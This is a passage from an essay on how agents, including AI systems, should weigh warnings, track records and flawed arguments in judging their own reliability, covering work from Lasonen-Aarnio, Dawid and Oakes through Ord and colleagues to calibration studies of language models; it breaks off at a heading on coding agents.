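Lasonen-Aarnio agrees that there is something wrong with ignoring a credible warning, though she thinks a person who ignores a misleading one may still have a justified belief. Her paper *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat* describes Lobelia, who is working on real forensic cases in a mountain hut. Lobelia evaluates the evidence in one case correctly and comes to know that Penelope committed the crime. A friend who specializes in expedition medicine then tells her that she has hypoxia and that her reasoning was probably flawed. The friend is mistaken, since people don't normally develop hypoxia at that altitude. Lobelia keeps her belief, and Lasonen-Aarnio thinks Lobelia may still know that Penelope did it.

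Lasonen-Aarnio criticizes the disposition that leads Lobelia to keep the belief. She evaluates a disposition by how often it would produce true beliefs or knowledge in the various normal situations where it might operate, compared with the other dispositions the person could feasibly have. Keeping one's beliefs despite every warning does badly, because credible warnings are usually right. Giving them up after every credible warning does better. It would be best to give them up only when the warning is right, but Lasonen-Aarnio thinks people can't normally do this. She compares them to climbers, who can't double-check their equipment only when they have made a mistake, because they would have to be sensitive to a mistake they had failed to notice.

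Criticizing a disposition is different from blaming the person who has it. If Lobelia had grown up in a community that taught her to be dogmatic, she might be blameless, but her disposition would still be bad. *No Work for Epistemic Dispositions* questions whether appealing to dispositions solves the problems that philosophers hoped it would.

It is convincing as an argument for a policy of heeding such warnings, though, if two conditions hold. First, the warnings must be right often enough. This is why someone needn't reconsider everything when a smirking practical joker claims to have slipped them a hallucinogen. Second, the agent must be too poor at telling accurate warnings from misleading ones to do better by heeding only some of them.

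### When an agent's self-assessment knows less than the agent

In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues that the second condition may not hold for AI agents. In his example, an agent examines the code of a widely used software library and correctly concludes that attackers could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, although it hasn't found any error. The agent's self-assessment, the part of it that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning.

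A designer could make the agent withdraw any conclusion that fails its self-assessment. Lasonen-Aarnio's argument seems to support this, but Agolli points out that the argument requires a stronger premise than that no agent can perfectly tell accurate warnings from misleading ones. An agent that could tell them apart imperfectly might still do better than one that heeded every warning.

He considers an agent that has received warnings about 1,000 of its conclusions. The reasoning was defective in 900 cases and sound in 100, so the warnings are right nine times out of ten. The agent gains one point for each sound conclusion it keeps, loses one for each defective conclusion it keeps, and scores nothing for those it gives up. Suppose the process that decides what to keep can use an internal signal, such as a measure of confidence, that is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the defective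 ones.

| Policy after a warning | Sound conclusions kept | Defective conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion only if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |

Without the signal, Lasonen-Aarnio's reasoning is correct, and the agent should give up all its conclusions. Because there are nine defective conclusions for every sound one, the signal helps only if it is more than nine times as likely to be present in a sound case as in a defective one. In the example it is 19 times as likely. If it were present in 80% of sound cases and 10% of defective ones, it would be only eight times as likely, and an agent that followed it would keep 80 sound conclusions and 90 defective ones, for a score of 80 − 90 = −10.

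Agolli then supposes that the self-assessment can't use this signal and has no information about how reliable the agent has been when it kept conclusions in the past. The self-assessment relies on the warning and a cue of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on the reasoning. If the cue is present, it approves the conclusion, because the conclusion is then more likely than not to be sound. Otherwise, it rejects the conclusion.

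| What the agent does | What its self-assessment does | Sound | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the conclusion | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Keeps the conclusion | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Gives it up | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Gives it up | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, since it approves 40 sound conclusions and rejects 880 defective ones. But a veto would matter only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. The self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those, so the veto would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37.

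This happens because the self-assessment is most likely to be wrong in cases of disagreement. The agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, and the signal is strong evidence that the reasoning was sound. A self-assessment that is right 920 times out of 1,000 is also only slightly more accurate than one that rejects every conclusion, which would be right 900 times.

If the agent keeps these 101 conclusions, it is akratic, because it holds them against its own judgment, but Agolli thinks this can be a sign of competence. Lasonen-Aarnio criticizes akratic people because they ignore their own judgment whether or not it is correct. This agent ignores its judgment selectively. It keeps 95% of the sound conclusions that its self-assessment rejects, but only 5% of the defective ones.

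The agent's objections in its self-assessment are still useful. When it keeps a conclusion that it approved in self-assessment, the conclusion is defective in 1 of 39 cases. When it objected, the conclusion is defective in 44 of 101. Suppose the agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it reports, loses a point for each defective one, and loses 0.2 points each time it checks the reasoning first. It should report the 39 approved conclusions without checking them. But if it checks the 101 disputed ones and reports only those that pass, it earns 57 − 20.2 = 36.8 points, compared with 13 if it reports them all unchecked.

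The case against the veto depends heavily on how the points are assigned. In the disputed cases, keeping the conclusions is worthwhile only if a defective one loses less than 57/44, or about 1.3, times as many points as a sound one gains. If it loses twice as many and the self-assessment's verdicts stay the same, the agent scores 5 without the veto and 36 with it. For a pilot who might run out of fuel over the ocean, a mistake is far more harmful than that. Agolli partly allows for this by separating belief from action. The agent can keep a conclusion while it marks the finding as contested or postpones anything irreversible.

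He also doesn't recommend that agents ignore their self-assessments. Suppose an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries in the ledger have the same identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it anyway. This conflict looks the same as the one about the software library, but here the agent should give up its conclusion. A designer therefore can't tell from a conflict alone whether to correct the conclusion or the self-assessment. Rewarding the agent when the two agree doesn't help either, because the agent could earn the reward with a self-assessment that approves every conclusion it keeps.

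Agolli would instead give the self-assessment access to the signal, or to a record of how often conclusions the agent kept after warnings proved sound. The self-assessment would then approve the disputed conclusions, since 57 out of 101 is more than half, and the conflict would disappear. This wouldn't be bootstrapping, because someone would have compared the agent's earlier conclusions with the facts. The self-assessment should also keep its own methods of checking, so that it can still disagree with the signal when the signal is wrong.

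The example shows only that such an agent is possible. Agolli chose the frequencies in the tables, and he assumes that sound conclusions are true and defective ones false, that a defective conclusion does exactly as much harm as a sound one does good, and that the check is never wrong. He says nobody has shown that any current AI system is like this. Experimenters have found internal signals of error in language models that the models' statements about themselves don't fully reflect. But those signals concern whether an answer is correct, and bad reasoning can produce a correct answer, just as good reasoning about misleading information can produce an incorrect one. The experiments also don't show that a model uses such a signal to decide which conclusions to keep after a credible warning when its self-assessment can't draw on that signal.

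To show that an agent's conclusion and its assessment of its own reasoning are separate judgments, Agolli suggests changing the signal to see whether only the conclusion changes. Experimenters could then change the evaluator's record to see whether only the self-assessment changes. It isn't enough for a model to say in reply to one prompt that a function is exploitable and in reply to another that its analysis doesn't justify this.

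They would also have to measure how well the signal works among the conclusions that the self-assessment rejects. In the example, 60 of these are sound and 880 are defective, so the agent gains by resisting only if the signal is almost 15 times as likely in a sound case as in a defective one. Without such a measurement, a designer has no good reason to think an agent does better by keeping conclusions it judges unjustified, and Lasonen-Aarnio's policy of heeding credible warnings is the better default.

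## Can an agent become calibrated by learning from its record?

An agent can measure its own reliability if it finds out how its earlier judgments turned out. Weather forecasters have an almost ideal record for this, because they give a probability of rain every evening and know by the next night whether it rained. Much of the theory is therefore about them.

### A forecaster who is certain of success

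*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves a theorem about a coherent forecaster who updates on each day's weather before making the next forecast. Suppose someone checks her forecasts on an endless series of test days. The checker may use any rule to choose the days, such as "days with a forecast of about 30%" or "days after rain", but must decide whether to include each day before seeing its weather. The forecaster must then assign probability 1 to the gap between her average forecast and the frequency of rain on the test days shrinking to zero.

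The proof treats her errors as a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Each forecast is her credence given everything that has happened so far, so under her own probabilities the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast has an expected value of zero. Total winnings after n rounds of such a game are typically of the order of √n, so the average per round tends to zero.

This certainty is troubling. Suppose that every evening the forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not. After 1,000 days, the maximum has exceeded her figure 800 times. By her own credences, the probability of such a record was below 1 in 10⁸⁰. But given that whole record, she considers her figure for tomorrow 50% likely to be too low, so she can't also think that it is probably too low. Dawid concludes that a coherent forecaster must completely discount evidence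 of her own miscalibration, however strong.

A coherent Bayesian can still learn about the weather if her prior allows it. Erin starts out certain that every day has an independent 30% chance of rain. Frank also assumes a fixed chance but initially considers every value equally likely, so after r rainy days out of n his forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2). If it rains on 600 of the first 1,000 days, Frank's forecast will be 60% and Erin's will still be 30%. Both start out certain that they will become calibrated. Frank's record changes his forecasts because his prior allows for frequent rain, while no record could change Erin's. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) explains that miscalibration can give a coherent Bayesian evidence about the sequence of outcomes, but never a reason to change her method of inference.

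Most people would tell Erin to raise her forecasts anyway. Dawid agrees, although he thinks doing so is incoherent. He recommends treating one's prior like a computer program for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it seems to work and replace when it doesn't. He admits that the replacement isn't guaranteed to work better.

In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane replied that no human could have the credences the theorem assumes. A forecaster would have to anticipate every future observation and every new meteorological theory, decide in advance how each would affect her forecasts, and never forget anything. He also pointed out that no finite record can contradict a claim about the infinite long run.

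Kadane's point explains why real agents can usually learn from their records without incoherence. The eyewitness who lowered her confidence from 95% to 75% had based the 95% on her memory alone, so the data about witnesses were new evidence, whereas Dawid's forecaster has already taken her record into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Roush's approach also avoids Dawid's result, because it represents the track record explicitly, with a separate function for reliability.

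### A world that contradicts every forecast

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could correct herself well enough to be calibrated whatever happened, but he didn't rule it out. Oakes (1985) did, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. In a simple version of his argument, it always rains when the forecast is below 50% and never rains otherwise. At least one of these kinds of day must keep recurring, and on those days the average forecast will always be at least 50 points from the frequency of rain. In Oakes's own version, the forecast only affects the chance of rain, which never equals the forecast. For example, a forecast of 30% leads to an 80% chance of rain.

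This defeats every deterministic method, meaning one whose forecasts follow entirely from what has happened so far. Telling the forecaster about the rule wouldn't help, because any number she announced would still be wrong. Real weather doesn't depend on forecasts, but traffic can. If drivers avoid every road that an app predicts will be congested, those roads will stay clear.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can become calibrated by choosing her forecasts partly at random, even if the weather depends on her method and all her past forecasts. The weather must not depend on the result of today's random choice. One simple method works as follows.

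1. The forecaster uses only the forecasts 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%.
2. She keeps a tally for each one: the number of rainy days that followed it minus the number it predicted. If she has said 49% on 100 days and it rained on 55 of them, the tally for 49% is +6.
3. If any forecast has a tally of zero, she announces it.
4. Otherwise, the tally for 0% must be positive, since that forecast can only be too low, and the tally for 100% must be negative. Somewhere in between, a forecast with a positive tally sits next to a higher one with a negative tally. She chooses between these two at random.

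Suppose the tally is +6 for 49% and −3 for 50%. She announces 49% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. Rain would increase the error if she had said 49% and reduce it if she had said 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite. Weighted by the size of the tallies, the two effects almost cancel, because a third of 6 equals two thirds of 3. No pattern of weather can keep increasing her error, since it would have to be wet when she happens to pick 49% and dry when she picks 50%. The tallies still drift, but much more slowly than the number of days grows. The one-point gaps between forecasts leave a small error, which she can shrink by using a finer list.

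The forecaster never looks at a cloud or a barometer, and the same method would make her calibrated about share prices or football matches. A calibrated record therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything about the subject. Stricter tests don't fully solve this problem. According to *Experts Don't Cheat*, some randomised methods become calibrated on every subset of the days that a computer program can pick out, and *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) discusses methods that pass any countable set of well-behaved tests.

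The record can't supply the ability to sort cases, which Ben the radiologist had and Amy lacked. *Calibeating* (2023) gives a method for correcting an expert's calibration without losing this ability. Each time the expert repeats a forecast, the method replaces it with the frequency of rain after that forecast so far. This would gradually correct Cara's overconfidence, for example.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

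In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) extends the complaint about certainty from calibration to truth. Suppose an agent sees an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and must judge whether the string is periodic, meaning that it repeats the same block forever. No finite number of digits can settle this. Belot calls an agent open-minded if, whatever it has seen so far, some further run of digits would bring its credence in "periodic" to at least 50% and another would bring it below 50%.

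An opponent who chooses the digits can fool such an agent forever. He extends the string until the agent's credence reaches 50%, then until it drops below 50%, and so on. He can do this even if another player adds any digits she likes between his turns. In this sense, Belot says, the strings that defeat the agent are typical. Yet the agent must give probability 0 to the whole set of them. Every method fails on some strings, so Belot objects only that the agent can't admit that it might fail. Changing its prior doesn't help, because the new prior fails on other strings and gives those probability 0.

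One reply is that the agent can ignore the troublesome strings, as people ignore the possibility that an evil demon is deceiving them. Belot answers that the strings are ordinary hypotheses, and that observation would eventually rule out every false one. Another reply is that rational agents shouldn't be open-minded about such questions. But someone studying a moon's tumbling motion may reasonably think it is probably chaotic and possibly periodic, and chaotic motion can look periodic for long stretches. Belot sees no reason why some finite set of data must settle her opinion for good. He adds that all Bayesian forecasters, open-minded or not, are miscalibrated on typical sequences of weather.

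The argument's weak point seems to be the word "typical", which Belot uses in a sense that has nothing to do with probability. In that sense, the frequency of heads in a typical sequence of coin tosses never settles down, because a player could force this by alternating longer and longer runs of heads and tails. Nobody expects a real coin to behave that way. The argument therefore doesn't show that a Bayesian agent is likely to fail, but it still seems wrong that an agent must be certain that it will succeed.

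A Bayesian could avoid this by giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities add up just as those of finitely many do. Without that rule, an agent can assign some probability to failing to reach the truth. Dawid's proof also uses the rule, but he believed that dropping it wouldn't change his general conclusion.

### Learning from one's record in mathematics

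An agent can also be wrong about calculations, which standard probability theory doesn't allow for. A coherent agent can't be 10% confident that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, even if it has never calculated it.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) relaxes this requirement by treating credences as prices. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and an agent with a credence of 10% has to buy and sell shares at 10 cents. A slow process keeps proving theorems as the agent trades. A trader exploits the agent if the trader's possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses don't. For example, if the agent priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. The trader's total risk would stop growing once the claim was proved, and after that it would gain 50 cents a day. A logical inductor is an agent that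 no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard.

Prices must eventually reflect any pattern that an efficient trader could profit from. If no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, the agent learns to price "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents. It also learns to trust a reliable source of unproved theorems long before it can check them, as the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Ramanujan's conjectures.

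The guarantee about calibration is more limited. Of the claims that the agent gives a probability of about 80% when they come up, the share that are true will approach about 80% if it settles at all. If it never settles, it keeps returning to about 80% but can be far off in between. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with claims in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the truth of every claim in a cluster depends on the same unpredictable digit of π. The right credence in each new cluster is 50%. But a cluster of a million claims follows only 111,111 earlier ones, so by its end at least 90% of all claims so far will be true if the cluster is true, and at most 10% if it is false. An agent with the right credences will therefore look badly miscalibrated most of the time. This makes a bad record weak evidence against an agent when many of the cases share a single cause.

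Calibration about mathematics is also easy to fake. *Experts Don't Cheat* notes that an agent can simply report the fraction of such claims that are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result. If an efficient rule selects some of the claims, and the agent can learn whether each one was true before it has to assign a probability to the next, then its probabilities for those claims are, in the long run, neither too high nor too low on average.

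A logical inductor also learns to have accurate credences about its own credences. It can handle a version of Oakes's world in which a claim is true exactly when the agent's credence in it today is below 80%. Over a series of such claims, the agent's credences get so close to 80% that no trader can tell whether a given one is above or below. Traders can respond only gradually to small differences in price, so they can't exploit the exact value, just as the weather couldn't depend on the forecaster's random choice.

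The agent trusts its later credences more than its present ones. Roughly, if it assumes that it will later be more than 80% confident in a claim, then under that assumption it is already at least about 80% confident in the claim. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as strong trust in the agent's own reasoning process.

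All of these guarantees concern the limit, and they put almost no constraint on any particular day. A logical inductor would still meet the definition if its prices for the first trillion days were replaced with nonsense, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a finite time. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on the speed of learning are poor and that the algorithm is impractical. They show that an agent can be uncertain about mathematics in an orderly way, but an actual agent has to judge its reliability from a short record.

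### Kinds of case and changing conditions

A record also has to be about the right cases. Suppose Frank moves to a town where each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. Over the years it rains on half of all days, so his forecasts approach 50% and he is calibrated overall. But his forecasts are 30 points too low after a rainy day and 30 points too high after a dry one. Dawid uses an example of this type to show that overall calibration is a poor test of a forecaster's model. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in AI agents that worked on tasks of up to 50 steps. Pooling confidence ratings from all stages of a task hid overconfidence that appeared only at the later stages.

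Frank could fix this by keeping separate records for days after rain and days after dry weather, but he can't do the same for every distinction that might matter. Twenty yes-or-no features divide the days into about a million kinds, and most of these would never occur in a lifetime. He therefore needs some idea of which features affect the weather, and he can't learn that from his calibration curve.

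Separate records are especially useful when conditions change. The doctor who was less accurate when exhausted was calibrated overall only because she was rested on three quarters of her shifts. If a new schedule leaves her exhausted on three quarters of them, she will be right only 80% of the time, and her usual 90% confidence will be 10 points too high. If she has kept separate records for the two kinds of shift, she can go on using them. But if the hospital buys a new scanner that she finds harder to read, both records may be out of date.

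She could then rely only on recent cases, but her estimate would be less precise. With 100 cases, an accuracy of 90% is uncertain by about 6 points either way. With 1,000 it is uncertain by about 2, but most of those cases may come from before the change. Very high confidence needs a far longer record. A method that works for every possible sequence, such as the randomised forecaster's, does not remove the problem, because its guarantee covers the record as a whole. A forecaster who is 10 points too low one year and 10 points too high the next can be perfectly calibrated over the two years combined.

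## How confident may a single argument or measurement make an agent?

Some questions come up too rarely for an agent to learn from its track record. Physicists can't use repeated trials to measure the risk that a new particle collider will destroy the Earth, so they have to estimate it by argument beforehand. Such arguments can give extremely small probabilities, and an agent that reads one has to decide whether the argument justifies that much confidence.

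### The chance that the argument is flawed

When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one in a billion chance of happening, the figure assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Write X for the disaster and A for the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

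Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk of disaster would be 1% if it were. The first product is very nearly one in a billion, and the second is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The total is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the expert's figure. It would hardly change if the expert had claimed to prove the disaster impossible.

The correction matters only when an argument gives an extreme probability. If the expert had put the risk at 10%, the same doubts would change it to 9.99%. An argument that makes something almost certain also needs the correction, which in that case lowers the probability.

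It is not pessimistic to guess that one in a thousand arguments is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as much as those in the leading journals. Even then, many flawed papers would not be retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic.

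An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his day didn't include radioactivity, which heats the planet. In 1954, an American nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model ignored the contribution of lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

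The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. In 1999, physicists calculated that a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory had a chance of less than two in a billion per year of producing a kind of matter that could consume the Earth. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

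The case for the collider's safety turned out to have a gap. Physicists had argued that it was safe because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying the Earth. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are, so the Earth's survival alone doesn't show that the collisions are safe. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected argument put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

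### Is the last figure arbitrary?

The total depends almost entirely on the risk if the argument is flawed, which is the hardest number to estimate. The table keeps the other two numbers from the example.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

An agent shouldn't reject the formula just because it replaces a careful calculation with a guess, since an agent that takes the expert's figure at face value is guessing too. Such an agent in effect assumes that the risk would be far below one in a million even if the argument were worthless, which is a strong claim to make without evidence. In reply to a similar objection, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people who have to choose can't avoid rough and contested probabilities. The engineers who warned against launching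 the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had no large statistical trials to rely on.

An agent can also work backwards from the risk it is willing to accept. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) shortly before it opened. Suppose we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the probability that the LHC destroys the planet must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues chose these numbers only as an illustration, but they thought that nobody had yet justified such a low figure.

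According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main analysis of whether the LHC could create dangerous black holes, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument for such a figure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the overall risk could be below 10⁻⁴⁰ only if the risk given a flaw were below 10⁻³⁶.

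The last figure is the credence the agent would have if it set the argument aside, so it isn't really arbitrary, and other evidence can raise or lower it. For example, dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and Ord and colleagues note that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The formula therefore gives no reason to avoid dropping pencils. A new kind of experiment that some physicists think could be dangerous deserves a higher figure, although 1% may still be much too high.

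The best way to lower the figure is to find a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Mangano and Steven Giddings's analysis has three parts. They first argue that any black hole would evaporate almost immediately. If black holes didn't evaporate, the collider would be dangerous only if they could quickly shed their electric charge, which also seems unlikely. If they could, Mangano and Giddings argue, a black hole would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or belong to a type that would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

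If each part had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. But if there were also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a shared assumption was wrong and undermined all three, the chance of total failure would be about 1 in 10,000. Repeated readings from a stuck sensor are limited in the same way, because they all share one fault.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that *Probing the Improbable* might itself be mistaken. Suppose there is a 90% chance that one should accept the expert's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that one in 100,000 is right. The average is still about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the expert's estimate.

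### How often measurements miss by more than they should

Scientists usually report a measurement with an error bar, a range that shows how far off they think it might be. In 1876 the French physicist Alfred Cornu measured the speed of light as 300,400 km/s, give or take 300. The modern value is 299,792 km/s, about twice as far away as his error bar allowed. Cornu had discussed possible sources of error for at least 75 pages. But *Uncertainty* (Beauchemin and Staley, 2026) explains that his 300 km/s was the precision he had aimed for, and that he had argued each source of error was too small to prevent him from reaching it.

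Cornu was not unusual. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined historical measurements and recommended values of physical constants, and found that the error bars consistently tended to be too narrow. A 98% range should miss the true value 2% of the time, but 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties missed. In seven smaller sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, between 7% and 57% missed, with a median of 14%. Henrion and Fischhoff compare this to the overconfidence that psychologists find when they ask people to estimate uncertain quantities.

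Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured at least five times. He compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference by the pair's combined standard uncertainty, σ. If errors follow the bell curve that scientists often assume, fewer than one pair in a million should differ by more than 5σ.

| Type of measurement | Differ by more than 1σ | More than 2σ | More than 5σ | More than 10σ |
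|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 32% | 4.6% | 0.00006% | Practically never |
| Medicine | 47% | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Seven physical constants | 42% | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58% | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |

The last row comes from studies in which several laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. These laboratories had no published value to match, and their results disagreed the most.

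Scientists estimate the typical size of their errors fairly well, as the first column shows, but large errors are far more common than they expect. In nuclear physics, disagreements of more than 10σ are only about four times rarer than disagreements of more than 5σ. If they followed a bell curve, they would be more than 10¹⁶ times rarer. An agent therefore can't fix the problem by widening every error bar by the same factor.

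Bailey argues that selective publication can't explain this, because if errors followed a bell curve, scientists would have to discard millions of studies to produce one false result at 5σ. Old or careless work doesn't explain it either, since leaving out measurements from before 2000 made little difference in most fields. In 1996, Germany's national metrology institute measured the strength of gravity and got a value 50σ from the accepted one. Its scientists took eight years to trace the error to a plausible but false assumption about one part of the apparatus.

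Bailey suggests that researchers find some hidden errors by checking whether results agree under different conditions, but can make only a few truly independent checks, so the errors that remain are sometimes very large. Six leading national laboratories did much better on basic physical standards, where they regularly compare results and share methods, though they may also share errors. Even at that level of consistency, about 0.1% of results would be off by more than 5σ, over 1,000 times the rate for a normal distribution.

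An agent can use this record to decide how much to trust a new measurement. Shlyakhter (1994), who found similar overconfidence in forecasts of population and energy use, proposed using past errors to allow for unsuspected ones in new estimates. He modelled the frequency of large errors with an exponential curve, which falls more slowly than a bell curve. In Bailey's data the frequency falls more slowly still, and Bailey notes that earlier studies with exponential results had left out some measurements. He also thinks the record supports the rule in particle physics that a discovery needs 5σ. Although the rule is far stricter on paper, in practice it may give physicists roughly the 5% error rate that many scientists want.

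### The rule of three

An agent can also test its own methods, and a simple rule tells it how long a clean record has to be. Suppose that each trial has a probability p of error and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without an error is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ,

where the approximation holds for small p. This chance falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, it would therefore take about 3,000 trials before a clean record became that unlikely. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n trials without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n.

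Here, "95% confident" means that if the error rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. To turn this into a credence, the agent needs a prior. If it starts by considering every rate equally likely, as Frank the weather forecaster did, it will end up about 95% sure that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Its credence in an error on the next trial will be 1 in 3,002.

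A single error during the test raises the number of trials needed to about 4,700. If the checker notices only half of the errors, even a test with no observed errors has to be twice as long. To show in this way that an error rate is below one in a billion, an agent would need three billion trials without an error, which would take about 95 years at one trial per second.

### How modest an agent should be

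Some people conclude that an agent should never be more confident than its known error rate allows. By this rule, someone who says he is 99% sure of finishing each project on time, but finishes many of them late, should not give anything a probability of one in a million. The rule would also resolve a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to use magic to kill an astronomical number of people unless you give him five dollars. If tiny probabilities count, a big enough threat seems to justify paying. Under the rule, your estimate of the probability that he can do it is too unreliable to act on.

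But a strict limit of this kind is incoherent. Suppose a lottery has ten million tickets and exactly one winner, and an agent errs once in 1,000 judgments. If the agent gave every ticket at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, it would have to expect at least 10,000 winners. Ord and colleagues cite a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million.

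The flawed-argument formula shows why the lottery differs from the collider. The agent may have misunderstood how the draw works, but such a mistake would give it no reason to think its own ticket is more likely to win than anyone else's. Its chance of winning is therefore one in ten million whether or not its reasoning is flawed. The error rate matters for the collider because the disaster could be much more likely if the safety argument is flawed.

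Yudkowsky also objects to a broader kind of modesty, which tells people to judge their reliability only by a general description that fits them. By that standard, someone who thinks her reasoning is unusually good should assume she is as reliable as the average person who thinks so. Defenders of this modesty usually argue that a crackpot could also claim to be an exception. Yudkowsky answers that a good Bayesian uses all the available evidence, including any training and practice that distinguish her from the crackpot. He adds that people can misuse any rule of reasoning, so potential misuse is a poor reason to reject one.

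He argues that the modest rule has absurd results if applied consistently. Nearly everyone who has believed they were far more intelligent than any human has been deluded, so a superintelligent AI that followed the rule would have to conclude that it was probably a psychiatric patient, despite everything it knew about how engineers had built it.

Yudkowsky thinks people should keep track of how often they and others are right, and adjust when they find a consistent error. He and his colleagues once spent about two months writing a script for a lesson, though one of them had advised improvising a lesson to see what happened. The script failed when someone tried it. He had heard her reasons and still trusted his own judgment over hers, so he concluded that he was no better than she at telling which of them was right, and became more hesitant to disagree with her.

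Yudkowsky seems right that an agent shouldn't ignore what it knows about its own case. If it has checked a calculation by two independent methods, it needn't assume the error rate of people who checked theirs once. But the modest side is right that feeling like an exception is weak evidence of being one. The scientists in Bailey's data also knew their own instruments in detail, and their error bars already reflected that knowledge. An agent that claims to be more reliable than others who reason as it does needs results to support the claim, and by the rule of three it may need thousands. It needs even more if it chose its argument for looking better than the alternatives, since a hidden error may have made the argument look good.

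## How well do present AI systems judge their own errors?

It is easy to test how well large language models judge their own errors. An experimenter can give a model hundreds of tasks, ask how likely it is to succeed at each, and compare its replies with the outcomes. Kadavath and colleagues began this line of work in 2022 by asking whether models can predict which questions they will answer correctly.

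Researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model can get a low ECE by stating its average accuracy as its confidence every time, much as Amy the radiologist did when she said 50% for every scan.

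*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error in two badly calibrated models, Qwen and Jais. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores for the possible answers by a single number before turning them into probabilities. After scaling, Jais's confidence was close to its average accuracy on almost every question, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

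### Coding agents that predict their own success

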